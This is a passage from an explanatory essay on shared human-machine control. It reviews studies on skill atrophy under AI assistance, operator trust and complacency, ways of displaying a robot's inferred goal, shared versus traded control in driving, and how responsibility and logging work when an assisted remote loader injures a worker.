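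It converts this difference to a scale from 0 to 1. If the student can already manage the situation alone, help adds little and the difference is small. It is also small if the situation is so difficult that she fails even with help. The software then compares several possible routes, scores each for both learnability and task performance, and starts along the best one. In the main version of the method, it also tapers the help:

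weight of the software's command = normal weight × (1 − learnability)

If the normal weight is 0.8, a situation with a learnability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.72, and one with a learnability of 0.75 gets only 0.2.

A weakness of the estimate is that it measures where help makes the most difference, which is not always where a person learns most. A beginner may crash at a fast bend every time, while the software handles it easily. Because the difference is so large, the method would treat the bend as an excellent place to learn and withdraw most of the help, although she may need weeks of easier practice first.

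Srivastava and colleagues began with artificial students in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier. After 300 attempts, students trained with PSN landed better on their own than students trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, ordinary blending, another shared-control method or no help. The researchers used a normal weight of 0.1 because higher weights made the students worse on their own without improving their assisted performance.

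They then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, for two studies in a driving simulator. In each study, ten people practised with PSN, ten with ordinary blending at a weight of 0.8, and ten without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after practising, so the researchers could measure each person's improvement.

| | Racing on a two-mile track | Parallel parking |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Two laps | Four attempts |
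| Unaided improvement, PSN compared with blending | About 5 times as much in lap time | Over 7 times as much from an unfamiliar starting angle |
| Unaided improvement, PSN compared with unaided practice | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but less improvement in lap time | More, with clear differences mainly from the unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions during practice with PSN | Less than half as many as in unaided practice | Less than 60 per cent as many as in unaided practice, but more than with blending |

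The results suggest that assistance can protect learners without preventing them from learning. The large ratios are less informative than they look. If one group improves by half a second and another by three and a half, the second has improved seven times as much mainly because the first hardly improved. With ten people per group, one fast learner could also change the average considerably.

Blending was also tested in a form that may have taught poorly. At a weight of 0.8, the software did most of the driving, and the researchers' own simulation had suggested that far less help is better for learning. A weight of 0.2 might have taught people more. The studies also did not separate the effect of choosing instructive situations from the effect of tapering the help. The estimates of learnability came from other beginners and stayed fixed throughout the session, so PSN did not follow each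 person's progress as it had with the artificial students.

The two studies did not measure atrophy, despite the paper's subtitle, *Reducing Skill Atrophy from AI Assistance*. The participants were learners, the sessions lasted about an hour, and the final test came immediately after practice. The results therefore concern whether people who get help might never learn a skill, and provide little evidence about whether an operator would lose a skill they have had for ten years.

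The simulator setting is fairly realistic for training remote operators, who also work from a screen, although neither study tested the delay of a remote link. Collisions in a simulator do no damage, so a company that trains its operators there can let them crash, and unaided practice produced the greater improvement in lap time. The case for PSN is stronger when operators practice on real equipment, or when repeated crashes would waste most of the lesson.

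### Pilots who could fly but lost track of where they were

Airline pilots offer a better test of established skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot how to steer, off.

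The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. When arriving at an unfamiliar airport without either aid, they strayed from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 1 of 48 with the autopilot on. They strayed from 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as somewhat rusty.

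The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, a skill none of them had been practising. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had a working one. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover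 only a few familiar failures.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more often (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots lost their skills by not following what the automation was doing. But pilots who were already weaker navigators might also pay less attention, and a correlation among 16 people can't show which explanation is right.

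The study also has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show directly that they got worse. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who tested people after four months without flying. Control skills held up well if people had learned them thoroughly, while memory for procedures deteriorated.

By analogy, an experienced remote driver may keep her steering skill longer than her ability to work out where the car is or which sensor to distrust. She probably needs that ability most when the software has failed. But the pilots had flown by hand in their training before automation took over much of the work, and an operator who has had help since her first day has had no such practice. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future training puts less emphasis on manual flying.

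### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed recent study of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres used the software on some days and switched it off on others.

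The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and in a similar period afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

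The decline is worrying, but exposure to AI may not have caused it. The patients differed between the two periods, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which barely changed the result, but they could not adjust for every difference. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as you would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

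Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, which is below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. The software may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if AI caused the decline, three months seems too short for doctors averaging 27.6 years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without AI. In a reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the bowel wall when AI was helping, and infer that the doctors were waiting for its markers. If so, they had adapted to the help rather than lost knowledge, and some practice without AI might quickly reverse the change.

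van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the study, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, so reallocation is also a conjecture. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

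Other studies are more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, with and without AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving when working without AI, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers report no evidence of deskilling but urge caution. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

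Help may even benefit beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently. The study covered only six endoscopists, but the result is plausible because the software shows trainees polyps they might have missed. Remote operators don't get this kind of feedback when software corrects their steering without telling them.

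The medical evidence therefore applies more closely to remote assistance, where a person interprets an image, than to steering a robot arm. It also doesn't show what happens when the help is always on, as it may be for a remote operator, because the doctors in both the Polish study and Okumura's still worked without AI some of the time.

### Practising without the help

Bainbridge's first suggestion for maintaining manual skill was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The kitchen arm's operator could spend ten minutes a day moving plastic cups with the assistance off. If she knows it is off, she won't wonder whether the arm is faulty. The sessions would also give her employer a regular measure of her unassisted skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, including separate records of performance with and without AI.

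A company cannot let remote drivers practise like this on a busy street. It could use a closed course, or a simulator if the idea of hands-on time is, in Bainbridge's word, "laughable". She says a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. A realistic simulator is easier to provide for a remote operator than for a pilot, because the operator already works at a console and screen. It should also include the real link's delay and compressed video, or the operator will learn to control a machine that responds faster than the real one.

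Drills need to vary as well as be realistic. In Casner's study, practice in dealing with puzzling instruments apparently did not help pilots with these failures. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. A drill might freeze one camera, or weaken the assistance without switching it off, and leave the operator to find out which has happened. Creating such failures in live work would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting the system.

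Drills can also target a particular weakness. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier project from the same line of research as PSN, uses shared control to choose which parts of a task to teach each student. For a robotaxi operator, those parts might be judging a gap or reversing round a corner.

Fading help is best suited to a new operator's move from the simulator to a real machine. One drawback, which the PSN studies did not examine separately, is that the joystick becomes more sensitive as the help fades. If the software's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight of the operator's command rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the same push has four times the effect. The operator should be able to anticipate this change, particularly if the weight varies from moment to moment. It is unknown whether fading also keeps a qualified operator's skill from declining. For qualified operators,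 short unaided sessions are simpler and show directly whether they can still do the task.

### When a skill can be let go

Some skills are not worth keeping, because practice takes time that an operator could spend on work or on learning something more useful. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots. Most people accept that they can no longer do long division quickly. If a robotaxi can always stop safely without a person, the agent who responds to its queries does not need to be able to drive it at 40 mph.

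The comparison with a calculator works less well when the operator has to take over immediately. Someone whose calculator breaks can usually get another, but a remote driver whose assistance fails in an alley has to steer or stop. An operator may also need a skill to judge the software, even if she never uses it to control the machine. If she has forgotten how a wet glass slips, she might not notice the software choosing a bad grip.

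Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how often the assistance fails and what happens when it does. Suppose an operator does 50 tasks a day for 250 days a year, and the assistance fails once in 5,000 tasks. She faces an average of 2.5 failures a year. If regular practice lowers the chance of an accident in each failure from 50 to 20 per cent, it prevents 0.75 accidents a year. Ten minutes of practice a day adds up to about 42 hours a year, so preventing one accident takes about 56 hours of practice. That is far too much time if the accident would only break a cup, but justified if it would injure someone.

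## Does the operator trust the machine too much or too little?

An operator who has kept her skill still has to notice when she needs it. She has to judge how much to trust the software, whereas in the robotaxi cases the question was how much weight the car should give to a person's answer. If she trusts the software too much, she may not be watching when it picks the wrong cup. If she trusts it too little, she may fight corrections that would have helped her, or switch them off.

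*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and can lead people to rely on it when they should not (misuse). Distrust falls short of those capabilities and can lead people to reject help that works (disuse).

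Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. An operator may trust the software but steer by hand because she has no time to switch it on, or she may distrust it and use it anyway because she is overloaded. A log of how often she used the software is therefore an unreliable measure of her trust.

Her trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for how well it follows changes from moment to moment. An operator with highly specific trust might rely on the software to grasp a mug but not a wine glass, and rely on it less once the kitchen gets dark.

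### Why rare errors get through

Suppose the software chooses each grasp and the operator approves it on her screen. The software is right 99 per cent of the time, so 10 of every 1,000 grasps are wrong. She spots nine out of ten wrong grasps when she examines them carefully, so if she examines all 1,000 this way, one wrong grasp gets through.

However, the operator has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors in her first 100 grasps. If she then starts to examine only one grasp in five, 8.2 of the 10 errors get through on average.

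| Software | Wrong grasps in 1,000 | What she examines | Wrong grasps that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 100 | Everything | 10 |
| Right 99 per cent of the time | 10 | Everything | 1 |
| Right 99 per cent of the time | 10 | One grasp in five | 8.2 |
| Right 99 per cent of the time | 10 | Only the 50 wine glasses | 1.9 |

An older version of the system that was wrong 100 times in 1,000 would probably have kept the operator alert enough to catch all but 10 of those errors. The new version is wrong only 10 times in 1,000, but if she relaxes so much that she misses 82% of its errors, 8.2 still get through.

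The last row assumes that nine of the ten errors involve wine glasses, which make up 50 of the 1,000 objects. If she knows this, she can check only those 50 grasps and still catch most of the errors. She can develop this specific trust only if she finds out which grasps went wrong.

Researchers use the term "complacency" for checking an automated system too little. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a simulator study in which drivers braked later in a takeover if the automation had been fully reliable than if it had worked half the time. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

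An operator can be complacent even if her trust is calibrated. She may believe, correctly, that the software is right 99 per cent of the time, but whether she should check a grasp also depends on the consequences of an error. In the example, each check has a 0.9 per cent chance of catching an error. If an error takes a minute to clean up, a check saves about half a second on average, so a five-second check takes more time than it saves. If cleaning up takes an hour, the check saves 32 seconds on average and she should do it every time.

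Hiring people who are sceptical of automation may not help catch its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of failures and low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, though they call for more research.

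### How silent correction could distort trust

In the grasping example, the operator knows that the software made the choice, but if the software silently corrects her aim, she may not know that there is anything to trust. No experiment seems to have measured how silent correction affects trust over time, so the following is an inference from the studies of felt control and Lee and See's account of how trust forms.

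Suppose an operator can reach 60 cups out of 100 alone and 95 when software helps her without telling her. Like the students who steered the dot, she will probably credit herself for the success. She relies on the software for more than a third of her results without trusting it, because she doesn't know what it does. She may move faster or attempt tighter gaps than she could manage alone. She would be doing so out of overconfidence in herself, even though it looks like overtrust in the software.

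The operator is more likely to notice a correction when it is large and unwelcome. Suppose the software makes 200 corrections in a shift, of which 198 help and two pull the gripper towards the wrong cup. She notices both of the wrong ones but only two of the helpful ones, so software that is right 99 per cent of the time seems to her to be right only half the time. Since she also believes she can reach 95 cups by herself, she may reasonably decide to switch it off, although she would then reach only 60.

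Lee and See argue that people base their trust in automation on what it has done, how it works and what its designers meant it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. An operator who first learns of the assistance from a bad correction can judge it only by that correction. If she had known that the software infers her goal from her joystick movements, she could have recognised a wrong guess and steered more clearly towards the cup she wanted. She might also have learned to expect such mistakes when two cups stand close together.

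But a visible correction need not damage the operator's trust. If the arm stops and she then sees the wine glass in front of it, she may trust the software more. If the correction is a bad one, she may blame the link or her own hand, and her trust in the software then stays the same for the wrong reason. It is unknown which of these reactions is most common.

### Showing the software's guess

One way to prevent such misunderstandings is to show the operator which goal the software has inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested four ways of doing this with 25 people, who guided a robot arm with a game controller. Software blended their commands with its own, and the researchers kept its method of inferring goals and blending commands the same throughout. They changed only how it presented its guess:

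- a box on a tablet around the object that the person most likely wanted
- boxes around all the candidate objects, with labels and confidence scores
- a voice that named the most likely object whenever the guess changed
- a voice that read out the confidence score of every object above 40 per cent.

Everyone tried all four, as well as assistance with no display and unassisted direct control, on two tasks. One was putting groceries on a two-level shelf, and the other was picking recyclable items out of clutter in a set order.

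With any of the four displays, the software's guess matched the person's real goal for more of the time than with no display, and the guess changed less often. The differences between the four displays were not significant. The software was the same with or without a display, so the improvement must have come from people steering differently once they knew its guess. Belsare and colleagues describe the drop in changes as fewer corrective inputs, but they counted changes in the software's guess, not people's corrections.

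The displays had less effect on trust. In the sorting task, the single box raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, but the other three displays made no significant difference. In the shelving task, none of the four displays made a significant difference. People's preferences also depended on the task. For shelving, 52 per cent preferred the full visual display and 24 per cent the single box. For sorting, 16 per cent preferred the full display and 48 per cent the single box. One participant said they had not looked at the labels or numbers while sorting.

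Belsare and colleagues conclude that trust depends on giving people information that suits the task, and that disclosing everything does not reliably increase it. The results support the second claim, since neither detailed display raised trust significantly in either task. The evidence that the task matters comes mainly from what people preferred. The single box raised the trust rating by similar amounts in both tasks, 0.88 points in shelving and 0.96 in sorting. Only one of these increases was significant, but that does not show that the tasks differed. Belsare and colleagues also suggest that rich information strengthened trust in the simpler task, but the single box raised the ratings most there too.

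A higher trust rating also isn't necessarily better. Some of the increase was probably deserved, because the software guessed correctly more often when people could see its guesses. But the study did not test whether people trusted the software less when it got worse, as they would if their trust were calibrated.

The participants could see the arm directly as well as on a screen. Some liked the brief spoken cues because they did not have to look back and forth between the table and the tablet. A remote operator already watches a screen, so a box drawn on her video would also avoid this problem.

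### When the help makes mistakes

Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 13 people use a hand-held controller and a video screen to direct a robot arm to grasp each of three coloured objects and place it in the matching box. In "shared control", the person moved the arm close to the object or box and pressed a button, and the software completed the grasp or placement. (Under a narrower definition of shared control, this is traded control.) In supervisory control, the software did all the moving, while the person approved its actions and corrected its errors.

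In the first experiment, the software made no errors.

| | Manual control | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 116 seconds | 83 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Workload score from a questionnaire | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Time spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71 per cent | 63 per cent | 48 per cent |

Twelve of the 13 preferred supervisory control. They also watched the arm less, which did no harm because there were no errors to miss.

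In the second experiment, the software made one, two or three errors in the six actions. Some were sequence errors, in which it chose the wrong object or box. Others were execution errors, in which it missed its grasp or put the object down in slightly the wrong place. People could correct an error only before they confirmed the action.

When the automation made three sequence errors, people took significantly longer and exerted more physical effort in both modes. Three execution errors had this effect only in supervisory control. The number of errors did not significantly affect mental workload, which the researchers estimated from people's eyes. Sequence errors usually took more physical effort to correct because the arm had to travel further. Twelve people said they would be more willing to use the automation if its errors were execution errors.

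When errors were occasional, 12 participants still preferred supervisory control. When errors were frequent, five preferred it and five preferred to do everything by hand. Some participants used the software for only one or two of the six actions when it often failed, while others kept using it and corrected it when necessary. One said a high level of automation was preferable even with an unreliable robot because it left them free to focus on other duties, which is a worrying reason for a supervisor whose main duty is to catch the robot's errors.

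These results suggest that people decide whether to use automation partly by how much work its errors cause them. An operator may therefore keep using software she knows is unreliable. Lin and colleagues assumed that fewer interventions meant more trust, but an operator may also fail to intervene because she has not noticed the error. Seven of the 78 supervisory trials failed, compared with five of the 78 shared ones, a difference too small to show that people missed more errors when supervising.

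The experiment also cannot show how people behave with software that is right 99 per cent of the time. This software failed in 17 to 50 per cent of its actions, so the participants had little chance to become complacent. Most were experienced video-game players, who may have found it easier than others to take over by hand.

### Does sharing control prevent complacency?

If people stop paying attention when they only watch, one remedy might be to keep them steering. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated this, comparing traded control with haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the software's steering as a force on the wheel and can push against it.

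Abbink argues that complacency results from the choice of traded control, not from automation itself. A driver who shares control keeps her hands on the wheel and can feel when the software is going wrong. She can correct it without switching it off, and over time she learns what it can do. He cites a 2008 simulator study in which the automation silently failed just before a bend. The drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had let the car drive itself ran off it. He would accept traded control once car makers take responsibility for what the automation does.

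De Winter replies that a total failure at the worst moment is rare. Shared control also brings only small benefits in normal driving. In one simulator study, it reduced the average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 cm, but people drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. If the driver steers as the software would, the force on the wheel may be too weak to feel, so she may not know whether the system is on.

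He also uses results from an experiment in which drivers had to swerve around a pedestrian. He supposes that the software steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into danger in the other 1 per cent. In 1,000 emergencies, there would be 10 collisions if the software steered alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Sharing control would cause more collisions because the driver can still steer wrongly when the software is right.

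The figure of 10 follows from his assumptions. In that experiment, the software always avoided the pedestrian when it worked, and the driver's wheel was disconnected, so every software error became a crash. De Winter says the software would cause fewer crashes than shared control even if it were only 75 per cent reliable. Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act faster than any driver can, and de Winter accuses him of excluding an inconvenient counterexample. A driver has no time to become complacent during a swerve, so Abbink is right to leave these systems out if the question is how to prevent complacency, but de Winter is right to include them if the question is which design causes fewer crashes overall.

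Petermeijer takes a middle position. He prefers traded control in simple, structured environments, where the software can give plenty of warning or stop safely by itself, and shared control in more complex ones, where it may fail without warning. He supports this with a graph of how well each arrangement would perform, which he and his colleagues call hypothetical. He also finds little evidence for Abbink's central claim that shared control keeps drivers attentive. A driver who has used it for a long time may stop paying attention even with her hands on the wheel. On a test track, drivers preferred shared control although they had to push against the wheel to pass close to a parked car, but this doesn't show that they were paying more attention.

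The case for shared control is weaker at a distance. In the 2008 study, drivers could respond to the failure at once through the wheel. With a delay of 250 ms each way, a remote driver's correction would arrive half a second later. Many robot arms also blend the operator's commands with the software's without sending any force back to the joystick. The operator is holding the controls but can't feel the software's limits, so Abbink's argument does not apply. A robotaxi that can stop safely before a person takes over is a better fit for Petermeijer's case for traded control.

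### A lack of long-term studies

No published study appears to have followed professional remote operators for months and measured how their trust changed. Belsare and colleagues, whose sessions lasted about 75 minutes per person, call for longer studies. De Winter and colleagues want data from real driving because the present arguments rest mainly on simulator data. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) described research on how people come to calibrate their trust as rather scarce.

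The closest work concerns pilots in the aircraft rather than remote operators. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a 2012 to 2014 study of how cultural and organisational factors affect trust in Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground. Air Force researchers then used this work in the field to study how pilots respond to the system.

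Short experiments are poorly suited to studying complacency. If software is right 99 per cent of the time and a participant sees it make 30 grasps, she has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no error. Researchers can add errors, as Lin and colleagues did, but then the software no longer seems reliable. An operator who supervises 50 grasps a day would see an error about every two days, and her checking might decline so slowly that she does not notice.

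Laboratory studies also leave out the influence of colleagues. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that gossip can counteract this by making false alarms seem rarer than they are. A new operator may therefore form an opinion of the software before her first shift, from what others in the control room tell her.

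## Who is responsible when both acted, and is the human still in control?

An operator may also have to answer for a correction she never noticed. Suppose she is driving a wheel loader around a gravel yard from a control room 30 kilometres away. The loader is moving at 2 metres a second when she sees a worker crouching over a drain 6 metres ahead. She steers 20 degrees left to go round him.

The loader's software has not detected the man, because he is crouching and dust covers his bright jacket. It has detected a stack of empty pallets on the left, and its safety filter keeps the loader at least 1.5 metres from any object, so it reduces her turn to 8 degrees without showing this on her screen. The loader had to move 1.5 metres to the left to miss the man. Her own turn would have moved it 2.5 metres by the time it reached him, and it would have cleared the pallets too. The reduced turn moves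 it 0.9 metres, and the bucket breaks his leg.

The operator saw the man and gave the right command. But she was the only person at the controls, so people will ask her why she did not steer further.

### Control that responds to reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted people rather than computers to keep control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore to remain morally responsible for them. The idea was popular, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) objected in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and so did not know what to design. Their paper proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

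Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's philosophical account of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. On this account, the process behind a person's decision has to respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise, and it has to be her own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from helping someone in the street fails the first requirement, even if he knows he should help. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar requirements to a person and the machine she uses, treating the two as one decision-making process.

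Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. It depends on what the system would do if things were different, as well as what it did. For example, a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The loader's software fails in a similar way. Everyone involved had a strong reason not to injure a worker, but the software would have made the same 8-degree turn if nobody had been there.

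These reasons need not be the operator's. A loader that overrode its operator's command to drive at a worker could still be under meaningful human control, because it would be following the reasons of its designers or of legislators. Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Her responsibility may come from something she did earlier. For example, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time is responsible because she chose to drink before driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this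 check too difficult.

One person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap that arises when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

### What the operator, designers and employer knew

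The people behind the loader could easily be in the same position:

| | What they knew | What they did not know | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Where the man was | That the software could reduce her steering | Whether to pass him or stop |
| Designers | That the detector often missed crouching people, and that the filter reduced turns near any object | That people in this yard worked close to the ground | The display, the filter, and what the loader does when the commands conflict |
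| Employer | That people worked near the loader, and that two operators had complained of sluggish steering | That the filter was causing the sluggishness | The layout of the yard, the training, and whether to use the filter |

Nobody fully understood the risk. The designers assumed that the operator would steer around anyone the detector missed, but their filter could stop her from doing so. The employer accepted responsibility for safety in the yard, but the manual mentioned only "steering assistance", and managers blamed the complaints on a slow connection.

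The definition is less strict than this suggests, because it also accepts someone who is "in the position to understand" the system. That could include the employer, who could have phoned the manufacturer and asked what the assistance did. It seems better to require that somebody actually had this information before the accident, because almost any system would pass if being able to ask its engineers were enough.

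People can still be to blame when there is a gap of this kind. The designers are probably the most responsible, because they knew about both weaknesses and could have fixed the problem easily, for example by making the loader stop whenever the filter changed a command by more than a few degrees. The employer had two warnings and did not investigate them properly. The operator has a smaller share of the responsibility. She could have stopped and waited for the man to move, but she chose to pass him because she expected the loader to make the turn she had commanded, which would have missed him.

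### Why the operator gets the blame

In practice, the operator might get most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person who is blamed for a complex system's failure, despite having had little control over it, a "moral crumple zone". The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

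One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

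In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One pilot pulled his stick back while the other pushed his forward. Neither could feel the other's movements through his own stick, so neither knew what the other was doing. The loader's operator had the same problem with the software.

Elish argues that after these accidents, people overlooked those who had designed the displays, skimped on maintenance or written the rules. She doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes, and the crew at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, but by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after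 the first overdose, investigators had already found the fault in the software.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators described the software failures two months later.

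Experiments suggest that this tendency does not depend on bad reporting. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In some versions, the driver had been looking for a podcast or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car's responsibility 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's 56 points below. But the researchers asked about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have been thinking of the driver's duty to stay alert.

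Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian, people blamed the second driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, both had made a mistake. If one was a human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less, by about 17 points in the first study. This difference did not appear in a later study in which the car had to hit either one person or five.

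The loader accident resembles the stories with one mistake, because the operator chose a safe course and the software changed it. But if her 20-degree command was not recorded, it looks as if she steered too little and the software failed to stop the loader. That would be two mistakes, and people tend to blame the machine less when both it and the human make one. None of the stories involved a remote operator, but they suggest that who is blamed could depend on what the loader recorded.

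### What the log has to show

A log of the accident needs at least four things:

| What to record | Entry for the loader |
|---|---|
| Command given | 20° left, sent at 10:14:03.10, received at 10:14:03.35 |
| Command executed | 8° left, at 10:14:03.37 |
| Reason for the difference | Safety filter: keep 1.5 m from object 14, "stacked material"; no person detected |
| What was on the screen | Picture taken at 10:14:02.85; no sign of a correction |

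If the log contains only the executed command, it looks as if the operator steered 8 degrees. If it contains both commands but not the reason, an engineer can't tell whether the software was avoiding the pallets, had misjudged the operator's goal or was preventing the loader from tipping over, and each would need a different fix.

The log should store the compressed picture that the operator received. Otherwise, investigators will judge her by the loader's recording, which is sharper and shows each event a quarter of a second before she could see it. The clocks in the control room and the loader also have to be synchronized. If the control room's clock ran 300 milliseconds fast, the loader would appear to have turned before she told it to. A log like this would probably also have settled who steered the Tesla onto the grass in Houston.

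Some methods, such as the diffusion method described earlier, produce no simple reason for their actions that a log could record. The log could instead store the software version, all the inputs and the random noise the software added. Engineers could then rerun the calculation with the man removed from the scene. If the result stayed the same, they would have direct evidence that the software was not tracking the reason to avoid him.

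Recording commands takes little space. At fifty entries a second and 100 bytes each, an eight-hour shift produces 1.44 million entries, or 144 megabytes. Video at 5 megabits a second would take up about 18 gigabytes for the same shift. A company could therefore keep all the commands and delete uneventful video sooner. The operator and investigators also need access to the log, because the company that holds it may be at fault. But operators have some reason to be wary, since an employer could also use a record of their every movement to count their mistakes.

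### Measuring control before an accident

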